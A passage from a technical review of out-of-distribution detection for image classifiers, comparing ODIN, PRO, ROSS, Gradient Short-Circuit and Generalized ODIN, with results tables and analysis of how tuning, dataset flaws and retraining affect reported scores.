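Another of Liang and colleagues' experiments makes it possible to separate the two changes. They tuned T and ε on one OOD set and tested the settings on the others. Since tuning on cropped LSUN chose ε = 0 for the CIFAR-10 networks, results with those settings show what temperature does alone:

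| Network and OOD set | Softmax score | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000 with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, TinyImageNet cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DenseNet, TinyImageNet resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| DenseNet, iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| DenseNet, LSUN cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, TinyImageNet cropped | 38.9% | 27.1% | 23.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, TinyImageNet resized | 45.6% | 32.9% | 25.5% |
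| Wide ResNet-28-10, iSUN | 40.6% | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, LSUN cropped | 35.0% | 21.8% | 28.1% |

For the best-known result, temperature scaling accounts for 28.1 percentage points of the 30.4-point improvement. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* also describes it as generally more effective than changing the input. But on resized TinyImageNet, perturbing the input halved the errors that the DenseNet still made after temperature scaling. On cropped LSUN, with ε tuned on cropped TinyImageNet, the perturbation made detection worse.

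The contributions were reversed on random noise. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, tuning gave T = 1 for both kinds of noise, so the fall from 95.4% to 0.2% on Gaussian noise came entirely from the perturbation. But results on noise are weak evidence about photographs, and Huang and colleagues found no benefit from perturbing the input on ImageNet.

### Why a large perturbation hurts

Detection improves as ε grows from zero, then gets worse. Liang and colleagues suggest that it gets worse because the first-order formula stops being accurate. The formula treats log S as linear along the step, but log S curves, and the curvature matters more as the step gets longer.

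Suppose log S rises by 100ε − 25,000ε² for a familiar image and by 40ε − 2,000ε² for an unfamiliar one. The familiar image has the steeper initial slope but also the stronger curvature. At ε = 0.001, it gains 0.075 and the unfamiliar image gains 0.038. At ε = 0.004, the familiar image gains nothing, while the unfamiliar one gains 0.128. The unfamiliar image gains more once ε exceeds about 0.0026.

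A long step can probably also do harm because the gradient points toward whatever the network uses as evidence for the predicted class. A large enough step adds that evidence to any image, even one that had little of it.

The useful range is narrow and depends on the network. Apart from cropped LSUN, the chosen values for CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0016. For CIFAR-100 they ranged from 0.0014 to 0.0038, and the largest value in the search was 0.004.

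### PRO: looking for the lowest nearby score

PRO, short for Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection, is also post-hoc, but it tries to make the classifier less confident. Chen and colleagues start from the observation that small perturbations reduce confidence more easily on OOD images than on ID images. If g is an existing detection score, they would ideally replace it with the lowest value near the image:

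g*(x) = min g(x + δ), over all δ that change no pixel value by more than ε

If the model's confidence stays high for inputs close to a familiar image but drops quickly for inputs close to an unfamiliar one, a small perturbation would leave the familiar image's score nearly unchanged and take away much of the unfamiliar image's score.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so PRO searches for it step by step. It computes the score of the original image and records it. It then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score,

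xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε sign(∇g(xₜ))

and records the new score. After K such steps, PRO returns the lowest score on record. Since ε is the length of one step, a pixel value can move by as much as Kε in total. An example setting for CIFAR-10 is three steps of 0.0003, and the search for settings allowed at most seven steps.

Keeping the minimum score guards against steps that are too long. Chen and colleagues observed that a large step in the direction meant to lower the score raised it for many OOD images. Because PRO also considers the original score when taking the minimum, it can never raise an image's score.

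The method can modify various scores. PRO-MSP uses the softmax score, PRO-MSP-T uses the same score with a tuned temperature, and PRO-ENT uses the entropy of the class probabilities. PRO-GEN uses generalized entropy (GEN), a variant with adjustable parameters.

### The argument from adversarial training

Chen and colleagues expected PRO to work best on networks that resist perturbations. Adversarial training produces such networks by training them on the most harmful small perturbation of each image. Suppose that this keeps the average worst-case loss on ID images below a number L. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the true class. If the true class is also the predicted class, then

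average of min log p > −L

where the minimum is over the allowed perturbations. The average of several numbers' exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average, a case of Jensen's inequality. Therefore

average of min p > exp(−L)

If L is 0.1, for example, the average softmax score of ID images stays above 90.5% even under the worst perturbation.

The bound limits how far the scores of familiar images can fall on average, but it doesn't imply that the scores of unfamiliar images fall further. Chen and colleagues reason that training never encouraged stability on OOD images, and they support this with measured score changes. The bound also doesn't limit the drop for any individual ID image, and a few large drops can raise FPR95.

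The experiments test the argument only loosely, because Chen and colleagues mostly chose networks for their resistance to common image corruptions rather than for the worst-case guarantee that the bound requires. PRO's best results came from a single CIFAR-10 checkpoint of one such network, on which PRO-MSP reduced FPR95 from 32.9% to 26.4%, and PRO-GEN reached 19.8% with an AUROC of 95.0%. On three other robust CIFAR-10 networks, PRO-MSP did no better than the softmax score. Its FPR95 was about two points higher on one, about four points higher on another, and practically the same on the third.

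### PRO and ODIN on the same networks

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on OpenOOD's standard networks, which had no robust training. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC. It includes the energy score because that score also uses the logits but leaves the image unchanged.

| Training set and OOD group | Softmax score | Energy score | ODIN | PRO-MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of six sets | 37.2%, 89.8% | 48.2%, 90.0% | 63.8%, 86.3% | 31.4%, 90.1% |
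| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 54.8%, 80.3% | 55.6%, 80.9% | 57.9%, 79.9% | 56.1%, 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 58.7%, 77.8% | 56.6%, 79.8% | 58.9%, 79.3% | 58.5%, 78.3% |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 65.7%, 76.0% | 68.6%, 75.9% | 72.5%, 74.8% | 65.0%, 76.9% |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 51.5%, 85.2% | 38.4%, 89.5% | 44.0%, 89.5% | 52.9%, 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, in sharp contrast to the 2017 results, ODIN accepted 63.8% of OOD images, far more than the softmax score it was meant to improve. The increase was largest on SVHN house numbers, where FPR95 rose from 25.8% with the softmax score to 68.6% with ODIN. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, FPR95 was 53.1% for the softmax score, 77.0% for ODIN and 38.2% for PRO-MSP. On MNIST digits, however, ODIN had the highest AUROC of all the methods compared, 95.2%, and PRO-MSP did slightly worse than the softmax score.

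On CIFAR-10, PRO-MSP beat the softmax score by almost six points of FPR95 but only 0.2 points of AUROC, so it improved the ranking mainly near the strict threshold. PRO-GEN did better, with an FPR95 of 29.6% and an AUROC of 91.8%. A method that compares features with their nearest neighbors in the training set did better still, at 27.5% and 92.2%.

The benefit mostly disappears on larger problems. On ImageNet, PRO-MSP improved near-OOD AUROC by less than one point and slightly raised FPR95 on far-OOD images. PRO-GEN had slightly lower AUROC than plain GEN on both groups. PRO helped more on an ImageNet network trained with PixMix, a form of data augmentation, where PRO-MSP raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.6% to 87.2%.

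Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for the decline. When they applied the same perturbation to networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, the scores of ID images changed more as the number of classes grew. PRO relies on the scores of familiar images staying stable, so it separates them from unfamiliar images less well on ImageNet.

ODIN's ImageNet results are mixed. Its far-OOD AUROC was 4.2 points higher than the softmax score's on the standard network. It was also higher on two of three networks trained with data augmentation, although Chen and colleagues describe a decline on all three in their text.

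### The gradient at low and high temperatures

ODIN and PRO seem to rely on opposite assumptions about the size of the gradient of log S. A small upward step raises log S by ε times the 1-norm of the gradient, and a small downward step lowers it by the same amount. ODIN, which steps upward, therefore works if familiar images have larger gradients, while PRO, which steps downward, works if unfamiliar images do. These two conditions cannot both hold at the same temperature for images with the same starting score when the steps are small.

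The temperature matters because it changes the gradient. The logarithm of the score is

log S_ŷ = f_ŷ/T − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

Differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

∇ log S_ŷ = (1/T) [∇f_ŷ − Σⱼ Sⱼ∇fⱼ]

The probabilities Sⱼ sum to one, so this equals

∇ log S_ŷ = (1/T) Σⱼ Sⱼ (∇f_ŷ − ∇fⱼ)

The gradient is a weighted sum over all classes except the predicted one, whose term is zero. Each term measures how quickly the gap between the predicted logit and another logit changes with the input, and the weights add up to 1 − S_ŷ.

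When a network is 99.9% confident at T = 1, the other classes have a total weight of 0.001, so the gradient nearly vanishes even if the logits change steeply. At T = 1,000, all classes have nearly equal probabilities, so with ten classes the other nine have a total weight of about 0.9 for every image. The gradient is then close to 1/T times the gradient of the maximum logit minus the mean logit, which is the quantity that ranks images at high temperatures. The factor 1/T also shrinks the differences between scores by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

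An invented example with three classes shows how this can reverse the effect of ODIN's step. A familiar image has the logits 10, 0 and 0, and an unfamiliar one has 3, 1 and 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gaps between the winning logit and the two losing ones have the same gradient within each image, with a 1-norm of 100 for the familiar image and 60 for the unfamiliar one. A step of ε = 0.001 then widens the familiar image's gaps by 0.1 and the unfamiliar image's by 0.06.

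| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score at T = 1, before | 0.9999 | 0.787 |
| Softmax score at T = 1, after | 0.9999 | 0.797 |
| Maximum minus mean logit, before | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| Maximum minus mean logit, after | 6.73 | 1.37 |

At T = 1, the familiar image's score has no room to rise, so the unfamiliar image's score moves slightly closer to it. On the scale that matters at high temperatures, the familiar image's score rises more. A downward step would improve the separation at T = 1, where only the unfamiliar image's score would fall noticeably, but reduce it at T = 1,000.

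### Whether the explanations of ODIN and PRO conflict

The formula suggests how to reconcile the two methods. Familiar images may have steeper logits, as ODIN requires, and still have smaller softmax gradients at T = 1, as PRO-MSP requires, because the network is already confident about them. This is an inference from the formula, not a published finding.

Huang and colleagues' work on GradNorm gives some indirect support. GradNorm takes gradients with respect to the final layer's weights instead of the pixels. Its gradients, computed from the distance to a uniform prediction, were larger for ID images at T = 1, but gradients of the loss for the predicted class were smaller for ID images. The 1-norm of the predicted-class gradient is 2(1 − S_ŷ) times the sum of the absolute feature values, so it contains the same factor 1 − S_ŷ. However, the ID and OOD gradients overlapped heavily with this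 loss, and the difference between them detected OOD images poorly.

Liang and colleagues' measurement at T = 1 also fits, since they found larger gradients for ID images than for OOD images with equal softmax scores. Equal scores mean equal values of 1 − S_ŷ, so the comparison removes the effect of confidence and mostly shows how steep the logits are.

Perturbing the input to raise its confidence score can still help at a low temperature, as the noise results for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet show. FPR95 depends on the least confident ID images, whose scores can rise even at T = 1. If their scores rise more than those of the noise images, the threshold rises and the detector rejects more noise.

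Chen and colleagues' explanation of ODIN's failure fits T = 1 well, but not ODIN's usual temperature of 1,000. They argue that ODIN raises the false confidence of near-OOD images while the confidence of ID images, which is already high, doesn't change. At T = 1,000, however, a typical score is barely above 1/N and has plenty of room to rise, so a ceiling on ID scores can't be the cause.

Part of the failure probably has nothing to do with the perturbation. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the energy score had an FPR95 of 48.2%, against 37.2% for the softmax score, so switching to logits alone did considerable harm at the strict threshold. ODIN's FPR95 was higher still, at 63.8%, and its AUROC was 3.7 points below the energy score's, which suggests that the perturbation did further harm. This comparison is approximate because the energy score isn't identical to unperturbed ODIN. A simpler version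 of Chen and colleagues' explanation could still be right: near-OOD images share many features with the training classes, so ODIN's step may raise their logits at least as much as those of ID images. That would not explain the even larger damage on SVHN, which counts as far-OOD.

PRO's own results show that temperature can't explain everything. The example settings for PRO-MSP-T on CIFAR-10 are five downward steps of 0.001 at T = 1,000. If ID images had the larger gradients on these networks, as they did on Liang and colleagues' DenseNet, stepping down should have hurt detection. Instead, PRO-MSP-T had an FPR95 of 31.9% and an AUROC of 91.5%, better than both the softmax and energy scores. Unfamiliar images were apparently more sensitive than familiar ones even at a high temperature.

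The different networks and OOD sets could explain this. So could the length of the search, since after five steps the score's curvature may matter more than its initial slope. Measuring the gradients at both temperatures on the networks where ODIN failed would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report score changes only for the ordinary softmax score.

Software differences can add to the confusion. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*, from a library of OOD detectors, uses the raw logit f_ŷ in its default loss where ODIN's formula has the log probability. The step then follows the gradient of f_ŷ alone, and dividing by T doesn't change its sign. The final score is an ordinary softmax without T, so the temperature setting has no effect with these defaults. The default ε is 0.05, about 36 times the value that Liang and colleagues mostly used for the CIFAR-10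 DenseNet.

### Measuring instability without choosing a direction

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) avoids the choice between raising and lowering the score. Its method, ROSS, scores 25 copies of an image, each with random noise added. It computes the median score and the median absolute deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the median. ROSS gives a bonus for stable scores, but only if the median is above the 5th percentile for ID images. Without that condition, an unfamiliar image with a consistently low score would also get the bonus.

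The results only modestly support PRO's basic observation. With a CIFAR-10 network and GEN as the underlying score, the spread alone separated ID from OOD images with an average AUROC of 70.5%, well above chance but far below the median score's 83.7%. Combining the two raised AUROC to 84.7% and reduced FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GEN without noise reached an AUROC of 90.3% on the same six OOD sets, so the noise seems to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

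ROSS accepts this drawback to resist attackers who alter images to fool the detector. An attacker can lower the scores of ID images or raise those of OOD images. Stoica and colleagues argue that ODIN offers some protection against attacks that raise scores, and PRO against attacks that lower them. On CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, ODIN's AUROC was 31.4% when the attack raised scores and 27.8% when it lowered them. A version of PRO had 28.4% and 38.8%. All four figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so neither method gave useful protection against either attack. ROSS reached 58.5% and 57.1% with the same underlying score as that version of PRO.

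### Changing the features instead of the pixels

Perturbing pixels requires backpropagation through the whole network. Gradient Short-Circuit instead changes the feature vector z near the end of the network. Gu and colleagues suppose that the network's high confidence on an unfamiliar image often comes from a few features that happen to match a known class, while its confidence on a familiar image comes from a broader set of features.

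The method computes the gradient of the predicted logit with respect to z and sets the 5% of features with the largest absolute gradients to zero. It then estimates the new logits with a first-order approximation,

f′ ≈ f + (∇_z f)ᵀ(z′ − z)

where z′ is the changed feature vector, and computes their energy score. The approximation avoids another pass through the later layers.

Suppose the cat class has the weight vector (4, 1, 1) and no bias. An unfamiliar image with features (1.5, 0, 0) and a familiar one with features (0.5, 2, 2) both get a cat logit of 6. Setting the first feature to zero reduces the unfamiliar image's logit to 0 and the familiar one's to 4.

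When z feeds directly into the final linear layer, the predicted logit is w_c·z + b_c, so its gradient with respect to z is the weight vector w_c. Every image that the network labels "cat" loses the same features, those with the largest cat weights. The first-order approximation is also exact in this case. The gradient can vary in direction only if nonlinear layers follow the features, so this case lacks the erratic gradients around OOD images that Gu and colleagues use to motivate the method.

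On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Gradient Short-Circuit had an average FPR95 of 7.9% across six OOD sets, against 24.6% for ODIN and 48.7% for the softmax score. It took about twice as long as the softmax score, while ODIN took about three times as long. Its CIFAR-100 result is less certain because FPR95 is 23.2% in the main comparison but 25.8% in a later test that seems to use the same settings.

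The ImageNet comparison is unreliable. Several older methods, including the softmax score and ODIN, have the same results on MobileNetV2 as on ResNet-50 to two decimal places. Two such different networks are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one set of baselines is probably wrong.

*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also perturbs the feature vector instead of the pixels. It uses a single perturbation step and, like ODIN, requires no retraining.

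## How tuning, test images and the trained network affect reported scores

In 2017, ODIN made far fewer errors than the softmax score, but it did worse than the softmax score on the CIFAR-10 networks that Chen and colleagues tested. Changes to the method can't explain this reversal. Published detection scores also depend on how the experimenters chose T and ε, flaws in the test images, and which network they trained.

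### ODIN's settings came from the test datasets

For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 random images for tuning. They searched ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95, and measured performance on the dataset's remaining images. A few published values of ε, such as 0.0005, fall between the steps of this grid, so the search must have been finer in places.

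Setting images aside ensures that no image is used for both tuning and testing. The larger problem is that both groups still come from the same dataset, so they share whatever distinguishes it from CIFAR, such as its subjects, sharpness or cropping. A detector in real use will meet images from sources that nobody anticipated and so could not have been tuned on them. ODIN's main results therefore estimate how well it works after tuning on the right kind of unfamiliar image, and they may overstate how well it works otherwise.

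The tuning also requires a fair number of images. Liang and colleagues tried between 200 and 2,000 images and found that FPR95 stabilized above about 1,000.

They respond to the worry about tuning by saying that the choice of OOD images "appears to be unimportant". They base this on the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they tuned on one OOD set and tested on the others. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical error rates, but these had to match because all six sets had led to the same settings, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. Only cropped LSUN, which led to ε = 0, gave different results.

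With the Wide ResNet-28-10, ODIN's FPR95 varied more with the tuning set, from 25.5% to 32.9% on resized TinyImageNet and from 21.8% to 31.3% on cropped LSUN. ODIN still beat the softmax score in every case.

This is decent evidence that ODIN's settings transfer between similar collections of photographs on a CIFAR-10 network. The other settings that Liang and colleagues published suggest that they don't transfer much more widely. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, tuning on noise and tuning on photographs led to opposite extremes of T. Tuning on the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes led to T = 1 and a tiny ε, which makes ODIN almost the same as the maximum softmax baseline.

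### Tuning on one dataset and testing on the others

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little proposed a stricter test in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Sample Detectors* (2019). The experimenter tunes a detector on one OOD dataset, measures it on all the others, and repeats this with each dataset as the tuning set. Hsu and colleagues cite the results in ODIN's favor because it outperformed several popular alternatives among the 15 methods compared. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, stress the more pessimistic but compatible conclusion that no existing method was ready for use, especially on images.

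Techapanurak and colleagues ran a modified version of the test with AUROC as the measure and additional OOD datasets. They also ran the usual test, in which ODIN is free to tune on the dataset it will face. They trained every network five times, so the two tests together give a fairly direct measure of what advance knowledge is worth. The table shows average AUROC for three OOD sets, including Food-101, a collection of food photographs:

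| Network and training set | OOD set | Softmax score | ODIN, tuned on the same set | ODIN, tuned on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 92.7% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.3% | 95.1% | 89.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Food-101 | 89.9% | 92.1% | 87.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 89.2% | 90.6% | 89.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
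| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Food-101 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 80.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 77.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 91.6% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | 84.4% | 90.8% | 83.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 76.7% | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.8% | 93.5% | 83.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 83.8% |

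In the last column, the dataset named in each row must be the test set, although the paper's text describes it as the one used for tuning. The softmax score needs no tuning, and its value in each row is exactly the same as in the usual test on that dataset. The ODIN figure must therefore be an average over the other tuning sets.

ODIN lost only one or two points on resized TinyImageNet when it was tuned on other datasets. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' reply, and it is unsurprising because the tuning sets included resized LSUN and iSUN, which are also shrunken photographs. The tuning sets included nothing as similar to SVHN or Food-101, and ODIN lost between 3 and 11 points on those two. On Food-101, it did worse than the softmax score with all four networks.

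In two of the Wide ResNet rows, ODIN had a slightly lower AUROC than the softmax score even when tuned on the same set, probably because ODIN is tuned only to minimize FPR95. On SVHN, accuracy at the 95% threshold rose from 80.7% to 87.4% while AUROC fell by about a point.

The Mahalanobis detector is more sensitive to tuning than ODIN. The version tested here combines distances from several layers of the network and must learn a weight for each layer. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, its AUROC on SVHN was 96.5% when tuned on SVHN and 68.9% when tuned on other datasets. Techapanurak and colleagues avoid this problem with a cosine classifier, which has no detection settings to tune.

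### Choosing ε from familiar images only

Hsu and colleagues wanted to keep ODIN's input perturbation, the small step that raises an image's confidence, without using any OOD images. They fix T at 1,000, on the grounds that higher values bring little further gain, and choose ε by

ε* = arg max over ε of Σₓ S(x̂)

where the sum runs over a validation set of ID images and x̂ is the image x after a step of size ε. In other words, they choose the step that gives familiar images the highest average score. The candidates are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. Since neighboring candidates are so far apart, the best of them may overshoot, and Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the chosen value if so. The procedure needs no class labels, and it yields one ε for all OOD sets instead of one for each.

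Liang and colleagues observed that the perturbation tends to raise ID scores more than OOD scores. Based on this, Hsu and colleagues argue that an ε that raises ID scores a lot should be enough to separate the two.

Detection depends on the difference between the two rises, but the rule measures only the familiar image's rise. In an earlier invented example, log S rose by 100ε − 25,000ε² for a familiar image and by 40ε − 2,000ε² for an unfamiliar one. The familiar image's rise is largest at ε = 0.002, where it gains 0.100 and the unfamiliar image gains 0.072, a difference of 0.028. A smaller step of 0.0013 would have given a difference of 0.039.

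The rule can also choose a perturbation that makes detection worse. If the unfamiliar image's rise were 60ε − 2,000ε², the rule would still choose ε = 0.002, because the familiar image's rise is unchanged. At that value the unfamiliar image would gain 0.112, more than the familiar one. At ε = 0.001 the perturbation would have helped, because the familiar image would gain 0.075 and the unfamiliar one only 0.058.

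The rule also can't select ε = 0, which would turn off the perturbation. Zero isn't on the list, and it wouldn't be chosen even if it were, because a sufficiently small step toward higher confidence raises the score of any image whose gradient isn't zero. Yet zero was the best value for all three of Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks on cropped LSUN.

### ODIN with and without OOD tuning

Hsu and colleagues compared ODIN under their rule with ODIN tuned on each OOD set. These are the TNR@TPR95 figures, the share of OOD images correctly rejected, for DenseNets:

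| Training set | OOD set | Softmax score | ODIN, ID-only rule | ODIN, tuned on the OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 47.4% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 56.3% | 59.2% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.5% | 48.7% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 22.3% | 59.4% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 23.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 18.9% | 35.3% | 70.6% |

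On CIFAR-10, ODIN seems to lose almost all of its advantage when it is tuned without OOD images. The share of SVHN images it rejects falls from 86.2% to 48.7%. On CIFAR-100, that share falls by about as much, but the share of resized TinyImageNet images it rejects rises from 42.6% to 59.4%.

Tuning on the test dataset probably didn't make ODIN worse. The last column comes from the Mahalanobis paper by Lee and colleagues, who trained their own networks, while the other two columns come from Hsu and colleagues' networks. Separately trained networks can give quite different results. Liang and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, tuned ODIN on resized TinyImageNet with a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, but their detector rejected 55.7% of the images, 13 points more than Lee and colleagues' did. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of tuning. Techapanurak and colleagues' comparison is better evidence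 because it keeps the experimental setup the same, though it tests tuning on the wrong OOD set instead of no tuning.

The list of candidate perturbation sizes may explain some of the loss on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues' best values were at most 0.0016 for CIFAR-10 and up to 0.0038 for CIFAR-100. If both papers use the same pixel scale, the smallest candidate, 0.0025, suits CIFAR-100 but is too large for CIFAR-10 unless it is halved.

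Hsu and colleagues tested both ODIN and the softmax score on their own networks, so the two can be compared without using scores from different papers. On CIFAR-100, ODIN under the rule had a higher AUROC than the softmax score on all eight OOD sets. But on CIFAR-10, it had a lower AUROC on all five sets of cropped or resized photographs, for example 88.2% against 92.1% on cropped TinyImageNet.

### Keeping the published ε

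A simpler way to avoid tuning is to keep a published value. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, a September 2026 study, uses the published ε = 0.0014 because its rule against using OOD labels excludes tuning ε on labeled OOD images. It then varies ε to see how much the choice matters, though it measures something other than detection accuracy.

The study asks how much a detector's score for an image would change if the detector had learned from a different sample of ID images. Its main example scores an image mostly by its distance from the nearest class average. The experiment redraws the ID sample 200 times, recomputes the score each time, and calls the standard deviation the "verdict instability". To a good approximation, the class average contributes

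instability ≈ σ / √n

where n is the number of ID images in the class and σ is how widely the class spreads in the direction of the image being scored. Cutting n from 400 to 100 should double the instability. On ImageNet, the median increase was a factor of 1.96.

The study then checks whether other detectors' scores track this instability. With ODIN's score oriented so that higher means more unfamiliar, the rank correlations were:

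| ε | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.273 | −0.221 |
| 0.0005 | −0.227 | −0.159 |
| 0.0014 | −0.179 | −0.087 |
| 0.004 | −0.142 | +0.002 |

Without a perturbation, the distance detector's decisions tend to be more stable for images that ODIN ranks as more unfamiliar. This relationship weakens as ε grows, and on ImageNet it disappears at the largest value Liang and colleagues searched. Only ε differs between the rows, so varying it even within their small search range noticeably changes ODIN's ranking.

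The correlations don't show which ε gives the best detection. The study computes them after removing the average differences between ID, near-OOD and far-OOD images, which a detector relies on, and a detector's decision can be stable but wrong.

The effect of an ε of 0.0014 also depends on the pixel scale. The study perturbs images after the standard ImageNet normalization, which divides pixel values by about 0.22, so a step of 0.0014 is about 0.0003 on the original scale from 0 to 1. Copying a published ε without checking the scale can change the size of the perturbation several-fold.

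### Black frames in the test images

Some of ODIN's test images had a flaw that no choice of settings could correct. Techapanurak and colleagues found that every cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN image distributed with ODIN's code has a black frame two pixels wide, which takes up 21% of the image. The files measure 36 by 36 pixels instead of CIFAR's 32 by 32, which suggests the frame was a mistake. Many later studies used the same files.

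They removed the frames and repeated the usual test, in which ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector tune on the OOD set. The table gives AUROC with the frame and then without it:

| Network and OOD set | Softmax score | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 94.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 96.7% | 94.5% → 97.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, LSUN | 95.6% → 93.7% | 98.5% → 96.4% | 89.1% → 93.6% |
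| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 93.9% → 91.8% | 95.9% → 92.2% | 96.0% → 98.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, LSUN | 95.4% → 93.7% | 97.2% → 95.1% | 92.7% → 96.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 83.7% → 79.3% | 94.5% → 88.5% | 93.0% → 93.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, LSUN | 82.9% → 78.5% | 94.7% → 87.9% | 91.7% → 85.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 84.5% → 80.9% | 91.7% → 87.1% | 92.6% → 96.5% |
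| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, LSUN | 81.9% → 79.2% | 91.8% → 88.1% | 80.5% → 91.1% |

ODIN lost 2 to 7 points in every case, more than the softmax score did. It kept most of its lead over that score, except on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet with TinyImageNet, where the lead fell from 2.0 points to 0.4.

The first row repeats ODIN's best-known test. Techapanurak and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that ODIN lowers FPR95 from 37.3% to 5.8% with the frames, close to the original result, and from 45.9% to 17.1% without them. The improvement without frames is still large, but ODIN accepts about three times as many OOD images as it does with them.

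The frame makes detection easier for ODIN and the softmax score, but the Mahalanobis detector did better without it in seven of the eight comparisons. The claim by Techapanurak and colleagues that the frame makes detection easier "without a doubt" is therefore too general, and because the effect differs between methods, the flaw also distorted their ranking.

Resizing could leave similar traces. Shrinking a large photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, or enlarging a small one, can produce edges and textures that the ID images lack, and a detector might respond to these instead of what the photograph shows. When its ID images are small medical pictures, the verdict-instability study guards against this by first shrinking every OOD photograph to the same 28 by 28 pixels, so that all the images undergo the same enlargement afterwards. This precaution doesn't measure how much resizing has inflated scores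 elsewhere. Removing the black frames did not address this problem, and three of ODIN's five photographic test sets consisted of shrunken images.

### Differences between trained networks

Retraining the same network design can change a detector's score by more than switching detectors does. Across Techapanurak and colleagues' five CIFAR-100 DenseNets, tuned ODIN had an average AUROC of 88.1% on resized TinyImageNet, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Hsu and colleagues' three CIFAR-10 DenseNets varied even more at the strict threshold. Under the ID-only rule, ODIN rejected an average of 59.2% of resized LSUN images, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so its three-point lead over the softmax score means little. Liang and colleagues did not report how much their results varied across retrained networks.

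The network design matters as well. On SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the training set, Hsu and colleagues measured these AUROC figures:

| Network | Softmax score | ODIN, ID-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 88.1% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 87.7% | 63.9% |

The two networks have the same classification accuracy, 95.2%, and nearly the same softmax result, yet ODIN fails badly on the ResNet and helps slightly on the other. The ResNet result resembles the failure on SVHN that Chen and colleagues reported. It also weakens the idea that poor tuning alone explains ODIN's bad results, since the same tuning rule was used for both networks. The rule may still have suited one network better, and these figures don't separate the effect of ε from that of the temperature.

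Scores can also depend on when training stops. The network in the verdict-instability study has no final classification layer, so the study fits one to supply the logits that ODIN needs. With the fitting software's default settings, training stopped while the loss was still a third above its minimum, and the software gave no warning. The study therefore used a stricter stopping rule for all its logit-based scores.

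In a January 2026 comparison of ImageNet networks, Krumpl and colleagues examined the effect of training more systematically. The networks shared one architecture, but the best detector depended on the training recipe. Most of the comparisons above rank detectors on a single network, so their rankings may not hold for another network of the same design.

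## Generalized ODIN: dividing confidence into two learned parts

Generalized ODIN chooses ε using only ID data, and it also changes the classifier. Hsu and colleagues gave the network two final branches, a class score h and a divisor g shared by all classes, and divided h by g to get the logits. The network still learns only from labeled ID images, but it must be trained with the new branches, so the method isn't post-hoc.

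### The probability argument

Hsu and colleagues begin with a variable d that has two values, d_in if an image comes from the training distribution and d_out if it doesn't. An ordinary classifier has no such variable. It has only ever seen ID images, so its softmax output is the probability of a class on the assumption that the image is ID, written p(y | d_in, x). The rule for conditional probability turns this into a division:

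p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

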